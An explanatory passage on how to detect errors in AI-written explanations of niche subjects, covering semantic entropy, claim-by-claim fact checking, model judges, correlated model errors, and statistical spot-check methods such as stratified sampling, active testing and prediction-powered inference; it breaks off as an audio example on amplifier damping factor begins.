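A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer on each attempt. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured variation in meaning instead. **Semantic entropy** takes three steps:

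1. Software asks the model the same question several times (ten in the main experiments), with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in each group, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p.

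Suppose the question is how many decibels it takes to double the loudness of a 1,000 Hz tone. Six answers mean 10 dB, three mean 6 dB and one means 3 dB. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The score would be ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten answers differed, and zero if they all matched, even if they all gave the wrong answer of 3 dB. The method would then rate the myth as safe as a well-known fact. This can happen with current models, since GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer to some physics questions in all 100 trials.

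Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and now-obsolete models. A random wrong answer had higher entropy than a random correct one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning. The researchers state that the method does not suit consistent errors learned from training data, which limits the share of errors it can catch in a subject full of myths. If 40 of a model's 100 wrong explanations repeat a myth that the model gives every time it is asked, the method can catch at most 60, however low the threshold.

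It also produces false alarms. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the year a television service began and others gave the exact date. The software put the two kinds of answer in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

For longer texts, the software turns each claim into a question that the claim would answer, then asks the model that question several times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of little-known people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But the software generates questions only from claims in the text, so it is unlikely to detect a missing condition, such as the word "lossless" left out of an explanation of matched circuits.

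### Looking up each claim

The factuality scores for rivers, disasters and car models came from claim-by-claim checking, which *FActScore* (2023) describes. Software splits a text into short facts and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. Later systems, including the HalluHard judging system, search the web for evidence. The score ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

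*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. All three can fail in a niche subject. The false radio explanation splits into about six facts:

- The standing wave ratio compares the highest voltage on the line with the lowest.
- At 3:1 the antenna reflects half the voltage.
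- It reflects a quarter of the power.
- That quarter is lost.
- A 100-watt transmitter puts 75 watts into the antenna.
- Adjusting the antenna recovers 25 watts.

A checker that uses a good handbook should mark the first three claims as supported, for a score of 50%. If it uses a hobby page that repeats the myth, it could mark all six as supported.

When there are few sources of any kind, the checker also flags true claims. Suppose an explanation makes 20 claims, 19 of them true, and the available documents cover only ten of the true ones. The checker marks the other ten claims as unsupported, and an expert has to examine all ten to find the one error. That is half the work of checking all 20, but nine of the ten flagged claims are true and were flagged only because the documents don't cover them.

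Splitting a text into separate facts can also remove the error. For example, an explanation might say, "The matching unit brings the standing wave ratio at the transmitter down to 1:1. The mismatch at the antenna therefore costs only 0.2 dB in the cable." Both statements can be true of 100 feet of ordinary cable at 3.5 MHz, but the "therefore" is wrong. The loss is small because the cable is short and the frequency is low, and the matching unit doesn't reduce it. Software that checks the two statements separately would pass both and miss the error.

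A more careful splitter would add a third claim, that the matching unit reduces cable loss. The checker would then need a document that addresses this claim directly, such as IZ2UUF's measurements with and without a matching unit. Few subjects have such a document for every causal claim.

### Letting another model judge

A **model judge** is a language model that grades a language model's output. A critic is a judge that also points out the errors. Judges are fast and cheap, but their known faults include favoring their own writing and grading differently when the order of the answers changes, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

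Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Everyone chose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in one field. Lay users later did the same. These are the rates of agreement, where coin tosses would give 50%:

| Who agreed | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
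| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay users | 80% | 80% |

The specialists objected to outdated or harmful advice that the judge often overlooked. The judge tended to rate detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists preferred short, plain ones. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that training on lay users' ratings made the judge agree more with lay users. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and the study measured which answer people preferred overall, not whether it was correct.

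Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, directly tested how well models judge correctness. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Human experts then graded 1,200 answers by six models, and five of those models also acted as judges. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

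| Judge | Had it right, no reference | Had it right, expert reference | Had it wrong, no reference | Had it wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, a judge was nearly useless on questions it could not answer itself. Even the small Qwen model did better with a reference answer than GPT-4o did without one. Newer judges can answer more questions, but they can still fail for the same reason when they lack the fact in question. In a niche subject, a judge will often lack the same facts as the model it grades.

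The reference answer has to be right. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with one written by an expert. Agreement fell to 0.21 when the researchers edited the expert's answer to be wrong. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had verified them, worked almost as well as the experts' answers, with agreement of 0.61, so an expert can save time by checking a reference instead of writing one. Skipping that check is risky. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing test.

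References also make judges agree with each other more often. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), reference answers written by GPT-4o raised agreement among 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4% and brought small judges closer to large ones in accuracy. Agreement alone proves little, though, because a reference that contained a myth could also make the judges agree.

### Criteria written by experts

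An expert can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of a full answer. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a rubric raised the correlation between a judge's grades and an expert's from 0.20 to 0.63. Part of that gain may reflect a weak starting point, because someone without financial expertise wrote the judge's instructions for scoring quality.

With a good rubric, some AI judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) had two experts and several models decide whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at an average kappa of about 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. *LexRubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.59 between a Qwen judge and three legal experts, with agreement on 79% of items. In *LEXam* (2025), a combination of AI judges came closer to the average of two legal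 experts than the third expert did.

These are strong results, but the experts had already done the hardest part, which is deciding what to check for. Checking whether an explanation includes the word "lossless" is easy once someone has written that it must. Matching the experts is also a modest standard when they agree only moderately with each other, as they did in *PRBench* and *LEXam*.

Other comparisons found weaker agreement between models and people. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from those of the official examiners. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges that gave highly repeatable grades but correlated only weakly with a human panel. Models can disagree with people even when the people agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*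 (2026), which compares two locally run judges with nine human raters, the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other.

### Several models can share a mistake

Polling several models may not get around the limits of one judge, because models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were ambiguous or depended on a document the models did not have, so the questions caused part of this agreement.

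At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models would have been right about 98% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another good model to catch.

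Disagreement between models can still help an expert decide where to look, but only modestly. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions, all 15 were wrong on five, and the other 205 had mixed results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, made 29 errors, 24 of them on the mixed questions. An expert who checked its answers to all 205 would catch at least 24 of the 29 errors, but only about 12% of the answers checked would be wrong, compared with 9.5% of all its answers. The weak models disagreed with Gemini so often that their disagreement said little about whether Gemini was wrong. A smaller panel of strong models would probably waste less of the expert's time.

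### Testing the checkers

Researchers can find out what a checker misses by adding errors to correct answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 questions that people had typed into Google. Software paraphrased the correct answer to each, then produced four versions with progressively more false details. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence first changes from July 4 to August 5, and in the last version the United States gains independence from Spain.

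A good checker should give lower scores as the damage increases. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the scores always fall as damage rises. Six model judges, all given the correct answer, had tau values between −0.70 and −0.86. Methods that split the answers into claims had values between −0.94 and −0.96. Llama 3.3 70B was in both groups. Its tau was −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the text and a small specialized model compared the claims, so the advantage does not come only from using a better model.

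However, the test favored claim-by-claim methods because each step added a similar amount of damage, and these methods count damaged claims. They also had a correct answer for every question, which may not be available in a niche subject. The damage was plausible changes to facts such as names, dates and quantities, so the results provide little evidence about detecting false causes or omitted conditions. The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, and newer judges may do better. Gharsallah and colleagues also cite an earlier test of 2,400 altered answers, in which model judges missed the loss of quality more than half the time on average.

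Judging a model's reasoning is harder than judging its answer. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to check 12 models' solutions to school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Sonnet marked the answers and looked for solutions that identified a necessary detail but then dropped or misused it. This error resembles that of explanations of niche subjects that leave out a necessary condition. Native speakers judged 179 of the same solutions.

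On whether the answer was correct, Sonnet and the native speakers had a kappa of 0.93. They then disagreed about why the wrong answers were wrong. Of the 142 solutions that the native speakers judged incorrect, the two sides agreed on the dropped detail in 72, or 50.7%. Chance alone would have produced 45.7%, so

kappa = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09.

Beesetty then recruited a second native speaker for each language. Where the second group gave a definite judgment, its kappa with the first group was 0.66, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. Sonnet's low agreement came mostly from its instructions, which had a slightly broader definition, a different example, and other differences in wording and format from the instructions given to people. When Beesetty gave Sonnet the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. With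 only one set of human labels, Beesetty could not have known whether the problem was the category or the judge.

One of the largest disagreements came from a faulty translation. An English problem mentioned puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions left that out. The official answer was 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. In 27 of 32 solutions to the faulty problems, Sonnet blamed the models for dropping a detail, while the two groups of people did so in only 4 and 8.

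### What to rank and what to hand over

A check that ranks explanations for an expert to review only has to move errors toward the top of the list. Manrique and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that an AI judge can do this. GPT-5.4 graded free-text answers on Colombian law from 1 to 5 using expert reference answers, and a legal team scored 323 of them without seeing its grades. The judge ranked the 15 models that wrote the answers much as the team did, with a correlation of 0.88. It was most reliable at the extremes, where the team gave the same grade to 89% of the answers it graded 1 and 90% of those it graded 5.

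The judge was too harsh on the answers in between. It rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practicing lawyer, while the legal team rated 41.8% useful. Its grades were useful for ranking the answers but not for estimating how many were good. A separate automated score for how directly an answer addressed the question was not useful even for ranking, because it barely correlated with correctness (0.08).

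The judge did better at the narrower task of detecting whether an answer cited a wrong or invented law. Its verdicts matched the legal team's in 91% of cases. It never flagged an answer whose citations the team had accepted, so every disagreement was a bad citation that it missed. Software could send flagged answers back without asking an expert, but answers with no flag would still need checking.

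None of these studies tested the five kinds of subtle error separately, so the next table is an inference from how each method works.

| Error | Repeated sampling | Claim-by-claim search | Judge with an expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Often catches it, because inventions vary | Catches it if the real document is available | Catches it if the reference covers the detail |
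| Outdated standard | Misses it if the model always gives the old one | Catches it if the search finds the new edition | Catches it if the reference is current |
| Confused quantities | Misses a consistent confusion | Catches it if the sources keep the quantities apart | Usually catches it |
| Wrong cause | Misses a consistent myth | Often misses it, because splitting can remove the link | Catches it if the reference gives the cause |
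| Dropped condition | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it if the reference includes the condition |

Sampling a model repeatedly, comparing answers from strong models and looking for unsupported claims are all useful for ranking explanations by how likely they are to be wrong. But passing these checks is not a reason to trust an explanation, because a widespread myth can pass all three.

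Software can replace the expert where the right result is already known. It can mark final answers, redo arithmetic and check whether a standard has a clause 7.4. An automated judge can also do much of the repetitive grading of explanations if it has a verified reference or rubric and its instructions have been tested against at least two people. Krumdick and colleagues' specialists needed about an hour to write and verify each question and answer, which a judge can then use to grade any number of models. A newcomer with a new question about feed lines has no such reference and would need someone who knows the subject to supply one.

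## Which explanations should an expert check?

Suppose a radio club wants to publish 1,000 explanations that a model wrote for newcomers, but the only member who can judge them has time to check 100. Checking only a sample is called a **spot-check**, and the choice of sample depends on the club's goal. If the club wants to remove as many errors as possible, the expert should read the explanations most likely to be wrong. Estimating how many of the 1,000 are wrong requires a sample in which every explanation had a known chance of being selected.

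A random sample and a sample of niche explanations can have very different error rates. An explanation counts as wrong here if at least one of its essential claims is false. Suppose 800 of the explanations cover mainstream subjects, such as Ohm's law, and 2% are wrong, while 200 cover niche subjects, such as losses in mismatched cables, and 25% are wrong. The collection then has 16 + 50 = 66 wrong explanations, or 6.6%. A random sample of 100 would include about seven wrong explanations, and a sample of 100 niche explanations would include about 25. But if a club took 25% as the error rate of the whole collection, its estimate would be almost four times too high.

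### How many random checks are enough?

Let p be the share of explanations that are wrong. One random check lands on a correct explanation with probability 1 − p, and n checks all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5% are wrong, 59 checks bring this chance just above 95%. Rarer errors take many more checks:

| Share of explanations that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting an error |
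|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the collection hardly affects how many explanations the expert needs to check. The third row would be 57 instead of 59 for a collection of 1,000, and still 59 for a million. The expert's misses matter more, since someone who catches only 80% of errors would need to check 74.

If 59 random checks find nothing wrong, the club can reasonably rule out an error rate of 5% or more, because a collection with that many errors would pass all 59 checks less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, since that probability also depends on what the club knew beforehand. As a rule of thumb, n clean checks rule out error rates above about 3/n, or about 3% for 100 checks.

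A clean sample does not show that the collection is free of errors. If 1% of the explanations were wrong, 59 random checks would miss all ten 55% of the time. If a cluster of 30 explanations rested on the same myth, the checks would miss the entire cluster about one time in six.

The assurance comes entirely from the random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the checked items prove by themselves. If an expert checks 59 of 1,000 explanations and finds all 59 correct, the only certainty is that at least 5.9% of the collection is correct. An expert who picked the 59 because they came first in the file or looked interesting could conclude nothing more without further assumptions.

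### Dividing the collection into groups

The club already suspects that niche explanations are worse, and a plain random sample ignores this. **Stratified sampling** uses it. The expert divides the collection into groups, called strata, checks a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its size:

overall error rate = 0.8 × mainstream error rate + 0.2 × niche error rate.

The groups need not get checks in proportion to their size. The most precise division, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, gives each group a share proportional to N × S. Here N is the number of explanations in the group and S is the standard deviation of the results, which for right-or-wrong verdicts is √(p(1 − p)). A group in which nearly everything is right has a small S, so a few checks are enough to measure it. For the club's collection,

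mainstream: 800 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 112

niche: 200 × √(0.25 × 0.75) = 87.

Of 100 checks, 56 should therefore go to mainstream explanations and 44 to niche ones. The standard error of the overall rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is then

√(0.8² × 0.0196/56 + 0.2² × 0.1875/44) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

| How the expert spends 100 checks | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, niche rate | Errors found, on average |
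|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole collection | 2.5 points | about 9.7 points | 7 |
| 80 mainstream, 20 niche | 2.3 points | 9.7 points | 7 |
| 56 mainstream, 44 niche | 2.0 points | 6.5 points | 12 |
| 100 niche | no estimate | 4.3 points | 25 |

(Correcting for the limited size of the collection would lower the standard errors in the first three rows by 5% to 12%.) A plain random sample would need about 156 checks to match the half-point gain in precision. The 56–44 division also finds nearly twice as many errors and gives a much better estimate of the niche rate, which is probably the figure the club cares about most.

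Leaving out the weighting can badly distort the estimate. If the expert finds one error among the 56 mainstream explanations and 11 among the 44 niche ones, 12% of the checked explanations are wrong, but the weighted estimate for the collection is 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 25%, or 6.4%.

The best way to divide the checks depends on error rates that nobody knows before the checks begin. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) warns that wrong guesses about these rates can make the result less precise than plain random sampling. If the club trusted the mainstream explanations so much that it gave them only ten checks, the standard error would be 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for a plain random sample.

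Choi and colleagues compared ways of dividing spot-checks among groups of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. Since they knew the right answers, they could simulate thousands of spot-checks and compare each estimate with the model's true accuracy of 80.5%. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when each got checks in proportion to its size. The ideal division, which requires knowing the results in advance, only reduced the error to 2.4 points. By the usual formula, a plain random sample would be off by about 2.8 points. Giving every group the same number of checks was therefore worse than not grouping the answers, because it used up checks on confidence levels that rarely occurred.

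For this to work, the stated confidence only had to separate better answers from worse ones. It did not have to be accurate, because the actual error rates came from the expert's verdicts.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also recommend starting with proportional checks. They took existing collections of human judgments and revealed each judgment only when a sampling method selected it. After they sorted the items into ten groups by a model judge's score, a further mathematical correction based on the scores reduced the estimate's squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main tests. Checking a larger share of some groups than others reduced the error more in some collections but increased it in others, where the judge gave confident scores to items on which human verdicts varied.

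They also tried spending some of the checks on a pilot to learn the best division. A cautious version of this helped with 17 of 19 question-answering systems but only one of the eight preference-judgment configurations they tested. The pilot could also make the final estimate look more certain than it was: intervals meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time. Extra checks on niche explanations make sense for the radio club because it wants to know the niche error rate and find the niche errors. If it wanted only the overall rate and had no good guess at the error rates, it should check each group in proportion to its size.

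### Giving each explanation its own chance

Two groups are a crude description of 1,000 explanations. Some niche explanations are riskier than others, and software can give each one a risk score. In **active testing**, the method of Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, an explanation's chance of selection is proportional to how wrong a second model, the surrogate, expects it to be. A simple average of the results would overstate the error rate, because the sample favors likely errors. Each result therefore gets a weight:

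weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

N is the size of the collection, M is the total number of checks, m is the position of this check in the sequence, and q is the probability that this check would select this explanation. The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the wrong explanations, divided by M.

For the first of 100 checks from a collection of 1,000, plain random sampling would give a q of 0.001 and a weight of exactly 1. If q is four times as high for a risky explanation, its weight is 0.32, and an error in it would add 0.3 percentage points to the estimated error rate. If q is a tenth as high for a safe-looking explanation, its weight is 9.1, and an error in it would add 9 points.

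The estimate is right on average, but it can vary widely if the risk scores are poor. Kossen and colleagues saw this with image-recognition models. With good risk scores, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler sets of images and about half as many on a harder one. But when the risk scores came from the tested model's own uncertainty, one model's results were worse than with random sampling, because some of its confident mistakes had scores far too low and were rarely sampled. A group of separately trained models identified most of those mistakes. In another test, a completely different type of model worked best as the surrogate because it made different mistakes, even though it was no more powerful. The researchers also gave every image a minimum chance of selection, which limited the weights.

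*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. A small model given a few labeled examples chose which answers of a model ten times larger to check. Across the main tests, the estimate's error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. The models are now old, and sorting reviews is much simpler than explaining feed lines.

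On a set of film reviews, active testing did badly until the researchers removed the reviews on which the tested model's answer clashed most strongly with the official label. They read 45 of the worst clashes and found that the label was wrong in 75% of them. These errors probably distorted the estimate because both models were confidently right about the reviews, so each review was unlikely to be selected but carried a large weight when it was. An expert who wrongly rejects a safe-looking explanation would distort the estimate in the same way, so rejections of safe-looking explanations deserve a second look.

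Longer answers exposed another weakness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested models that write out their answers in free text and found that the reweighting method no longer beat random sampling. Too often the surrogate was confident where the tested model was not, and a few huge weights dominated the estimate. They went back to groups. A cheaper model answers each question ten times, and software sorts the questions into five groups by semantic entropy, the measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. All questions with ten matching answers form one group. Each group then gets checks in proportion to

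N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75),

where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. Without the 0.75, the group with ten matching answers would have p = 1 and get almost no checks. With it, a question in that group is always at least 60% as likely to get a check as a question in any other group.

The method needed 15% to 28% fewer checks than random sampling for the same precision, averaging 22.9% fewer across four tests. On difficult science questions from GPQA, with the small GPT-5.4 Nano guiding checks of GPT-5.4, 22 checks gave the same precision as 30 random ones. In all four tests, software could compare the final answers with known results. Experts would disagree more about whether an explanation is wrong, and the researchers expect that kind of noise to make the method harder to apply.

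### Correcting a cheap judge

A model judge can read the entire collection, but its average verdict may be far off. **Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data of all kinds, uses a few expert verdicts to measure the judge's bias and subtract it:

estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average − expert's average on the small set).

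For example, a judge reads 10,000 explanations and marks 12% as wrong. An expert checks another 200 at random from the same source and finds 16 wrong, or 8%. The judge marks 22 of the same 200, or 11%. It therefore overstated the error rate by 3 points on the explanations that both of them read, and the estimate is

12% − (11% − 8%) = 9%.

The precision depends on how often the judge and the expert disagree about individual explanations. Suppose 14 of the judge's 22 marks were right and eight were false alarms, and it missed two errors. Let d be the judge's verdict minus the expert's, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The standard error is

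√(variance of d/200 + variance of the judge's verdicts/10,000) = √(0.0491/200 + 0.1056/10,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The expert's 200 checks alone would have a standard error of 1.9 points. Reaching 1.6 without the judge would take nearly 290 checks, so the judge saves the expert about 30% of the work. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 6% to 12%. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that such intervals contain the true value as often as they should, whereas intervals from an earlier correction method did not.

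A worse judge that raised 12 false alarms and missed 12 errors among the 200 would have zero bias, but using it would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is higher than without a judge. When only 8% of explanations are wrong, an unbiased judge helps only if it disagrees with the expert less than about 7% of the time. Overall agreement is a poor guide to whether a judge helps, since one that passed every explanation would agree with the expert 92% of the time and add no information.

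Choi and colleagues found the same problem in practice, with a different correction. They estimate how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and then calculate

accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted).

If the judge accepts wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, the denominator is close to zero, and small uncertainties in the rates become large ones in the result. Eight models judged each other's answers on MMLU-Pro. Only six of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels compared with checking answers directly, and on a test with images none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet measuring its error rates precisely enough would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. The best pairing, in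 which GPT-5.5 judged a much weaker Llama model, would have cut the labels by about 31%. The calculation favors the judges because it assumes unlimited free judgments and leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judges on.

A refinement of prediction-powered inference reduces the judge's influence when it seems unreliable. This is sure to improve on expert labels alone only when there are many labels, although its developers wrote that it always does. With few labels, the method must use the expert's verdicts to estimate both the error rate and the judge's quality, and mistakes about the judge can add more error than the judge removes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the judge's correlation with the expert exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert checks. That threshold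 is 0.24 for 20 checks and 0.14 for 50. A safer version, which uses separate halves of the checks for the two estimates, requires 0.35 and 0.21. A decent judge can clear these thresholds, but its verdicts may hardly correlate with an expert's in a subject where it repeats the same myths as the model it grades.

The judge's accuracy can also vary within a collection, so *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the correction with stratified sampling. The radio club could use the judge's corrected verdicts for mainstream explanations and rely mostly on the expert for niche ones.

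The best ratio of judge to expert also depends on cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of the judge's explanations that an expert should also check:

share = √[(judge's cost / expert's cost) × E/(V − E)]

E is the average squared difference between the judge's and the expert's verdicts, and V is the variance of the expert's verdicts. In the example with ten disagreements, E is 0.05 and V is 0.0736. If an expert check costs 1,000 times as much as a judgment, the share the expert should check is 0.046, or about one explanation in 22. If E is nearly as large as V, the formula no longer applies, and the expert should check every explanation in the sample without using the judge.

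In one test, a version that sent harder cases to the more expensive rater needed only about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision. However, the expensive rater was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten votes per case, and the settings came from similar earlier comparisons. The gains were smaller when the researchers had to learn the settings from 200 fresh labels. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) used human labels of politeness, stance and bias in texts, and reports savings of over 25% from asking people mainly about cases where a model was unsure. A saving of about 25% is therefore more realistic than 60%, and in a niche subject there could be no saving at all.

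### What makes an explanation risky?

The formulas work with any risk score, but a good one saves the expert more time. Earlier evidence supports several signals, though none of the sampling studies tested them on explanations of radio or hearing.

| Signal | Reason to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A rare subject, or one company's product | Models did much worse on obscure rivers and on GE scanner operations than on familiar material | Myths about common subjects, such as 3 dB doubling loudness |
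| Exact numbers, dates and clause numbers | A model often cannot deduce them and has to remember them | Wrong causes and dropped conditions |
| Contradictions between strong models | At least one of the models must be wrong | Mistakes that the models share |
| A known myth | An expert can list myths, and software can search for them | Myths that nobody has listed |
| Danger, damage or expense if the advice is wrong | An error would do more harm | Errors in harmless advice |

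Danger makes an error more harmful but, unlike the other signals, does not make one more likely. An expert who wants to prevent harm can rank explanations by multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it would do. Suppose an explanation of how to discharge the capacitors in a high-voltage amplifier has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error there would do 100 times as much harm as one in an account of how a standard developed. The expert should check the amplifier explanation first even if the other has a 25% chance of being wrong, since 0.02 × 100 is eight times 0.25.

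Cautious wording did not reliably accompany mistakes in the MRI answers, so it is a poor guide to which explanations need checking. A model's stated confidence is more useful for sorting answers than for judging any one of them. All eight models that Choi and colleagues tested were overconfident on the test with images, by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by almost 60 for the worst model.

### Why some checks must stay random

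Every signal in the table misses some errors, and an expert who reads only flagged explanations will never find out which. Suppose that 60 of the club's 1,000 explanations are wrong. Thirty are guesses that change each time someone asks the model the same question. The other 30 repeat one myth, which the model gives every time. The risk score measures how much repeated answers vary, so the 200 explanations it flags include all 30 guesses but none of the explanations that repeat the myth.

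If the expert checks 100 explanations, all of them flagged, about 15 will be wrong. The club would conclude that about 30 of the 200 flagged explanations are wrong. If it assumed that the unflagged ones were all correct, it would report an error rate of 3%, when the true rate is 6%. Checking the other 100 flagged explanations would make the club more certain of the 3% figure without correcting it.

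Random checks of the other 800 explanations can reveal the myth. Once the expert finds one example, they can find the rest in a few minutes by searching the collection for the same claim. The last column of the next table assumes that this search finds all 30, which is optimistic if the wording varies.

| Checks of flagged explanations | Random checks of the rest | Guesses found | Chance of meeting the myth | Errors found after the search, on average |
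|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 15 | 0% | 15 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 53% | 28 |
| 50 | 50 | 7 or 8 | 85% | 33 |

The numbers are invented, and the best division between flagged and random checks depends on whether the unflagged errors are related. If all 30 were unrelated, each random check would find 0.04 errors on average and each flagged check 0.15, so an expert who only wanted to find errors would have little reason to check at random. But the expert can't know whether the errors are related without making some random checks.

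The even division also lets the club estimate the overall error rate. With each group's result weighted by its size, the estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 100. That random sample would find only about six errors before any search.

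## How should an expert check one explanation?

The sampling methods treat the expert's verdicts as the truth, but experts make mistakes too. A specialist who reads straight through an explanation can accept a false sentence because it follows two true ones. This procedure makes that less likely:

1. Write a short answer to the question before reading the explanation.
2. Mark the essential claims.
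3. Check each essential claim by calculation or against a primary source, such as a standard, a data sheet or a published measurement.
4. Test the explanation in a limiting case, where some quantity becomes zero or extremely large.
5. Look for conditions that the explanation leaves out.
6. Record the type and severity of each error.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, but parts of it have some support. Doctors who formed their own view before seeing a program's diagnosis deferred to it less, though on average they were no more accurate. Writing an answer first doesn't seem to make experts stubborn. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD students judge claims from AI-written research reports in their own specialties, then showed them an AI checker's verdicts and reasons. Students switched to the correct verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where only the checker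 had been right, and kept the correct verdict in 19 of the 23 where only they had been right. No group saw the checker's verdicts first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered.

Experts need a reminder to check sources. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten scientists read a model's answers about their own papers. Only one set out to check the citations, although the model often invented parts of them. Experts also need to search separately for missing conditions. In an example from the same project, an answer correctly listed four measurements engineers had made on a set of microphones, but left out details such as the frequency and sound pressure level of the sensitivity test. The specialists considered the answer misleading without these details because the measured performance depends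 on the test conditions.

Marking essential claims, testing limiting cases and recording severity are practices without experimental support. There is at least a good reason to record severity separately from error type, since many different errors can mislead a reader. Martin-Boyle's team removed "misleading" from its list of error types for this reason.

### An audio example: does a higher damping factor give tighter bass?

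Suppose a newcomer to hi-fi asks what an amplifier's damping factor means, and a model answers:

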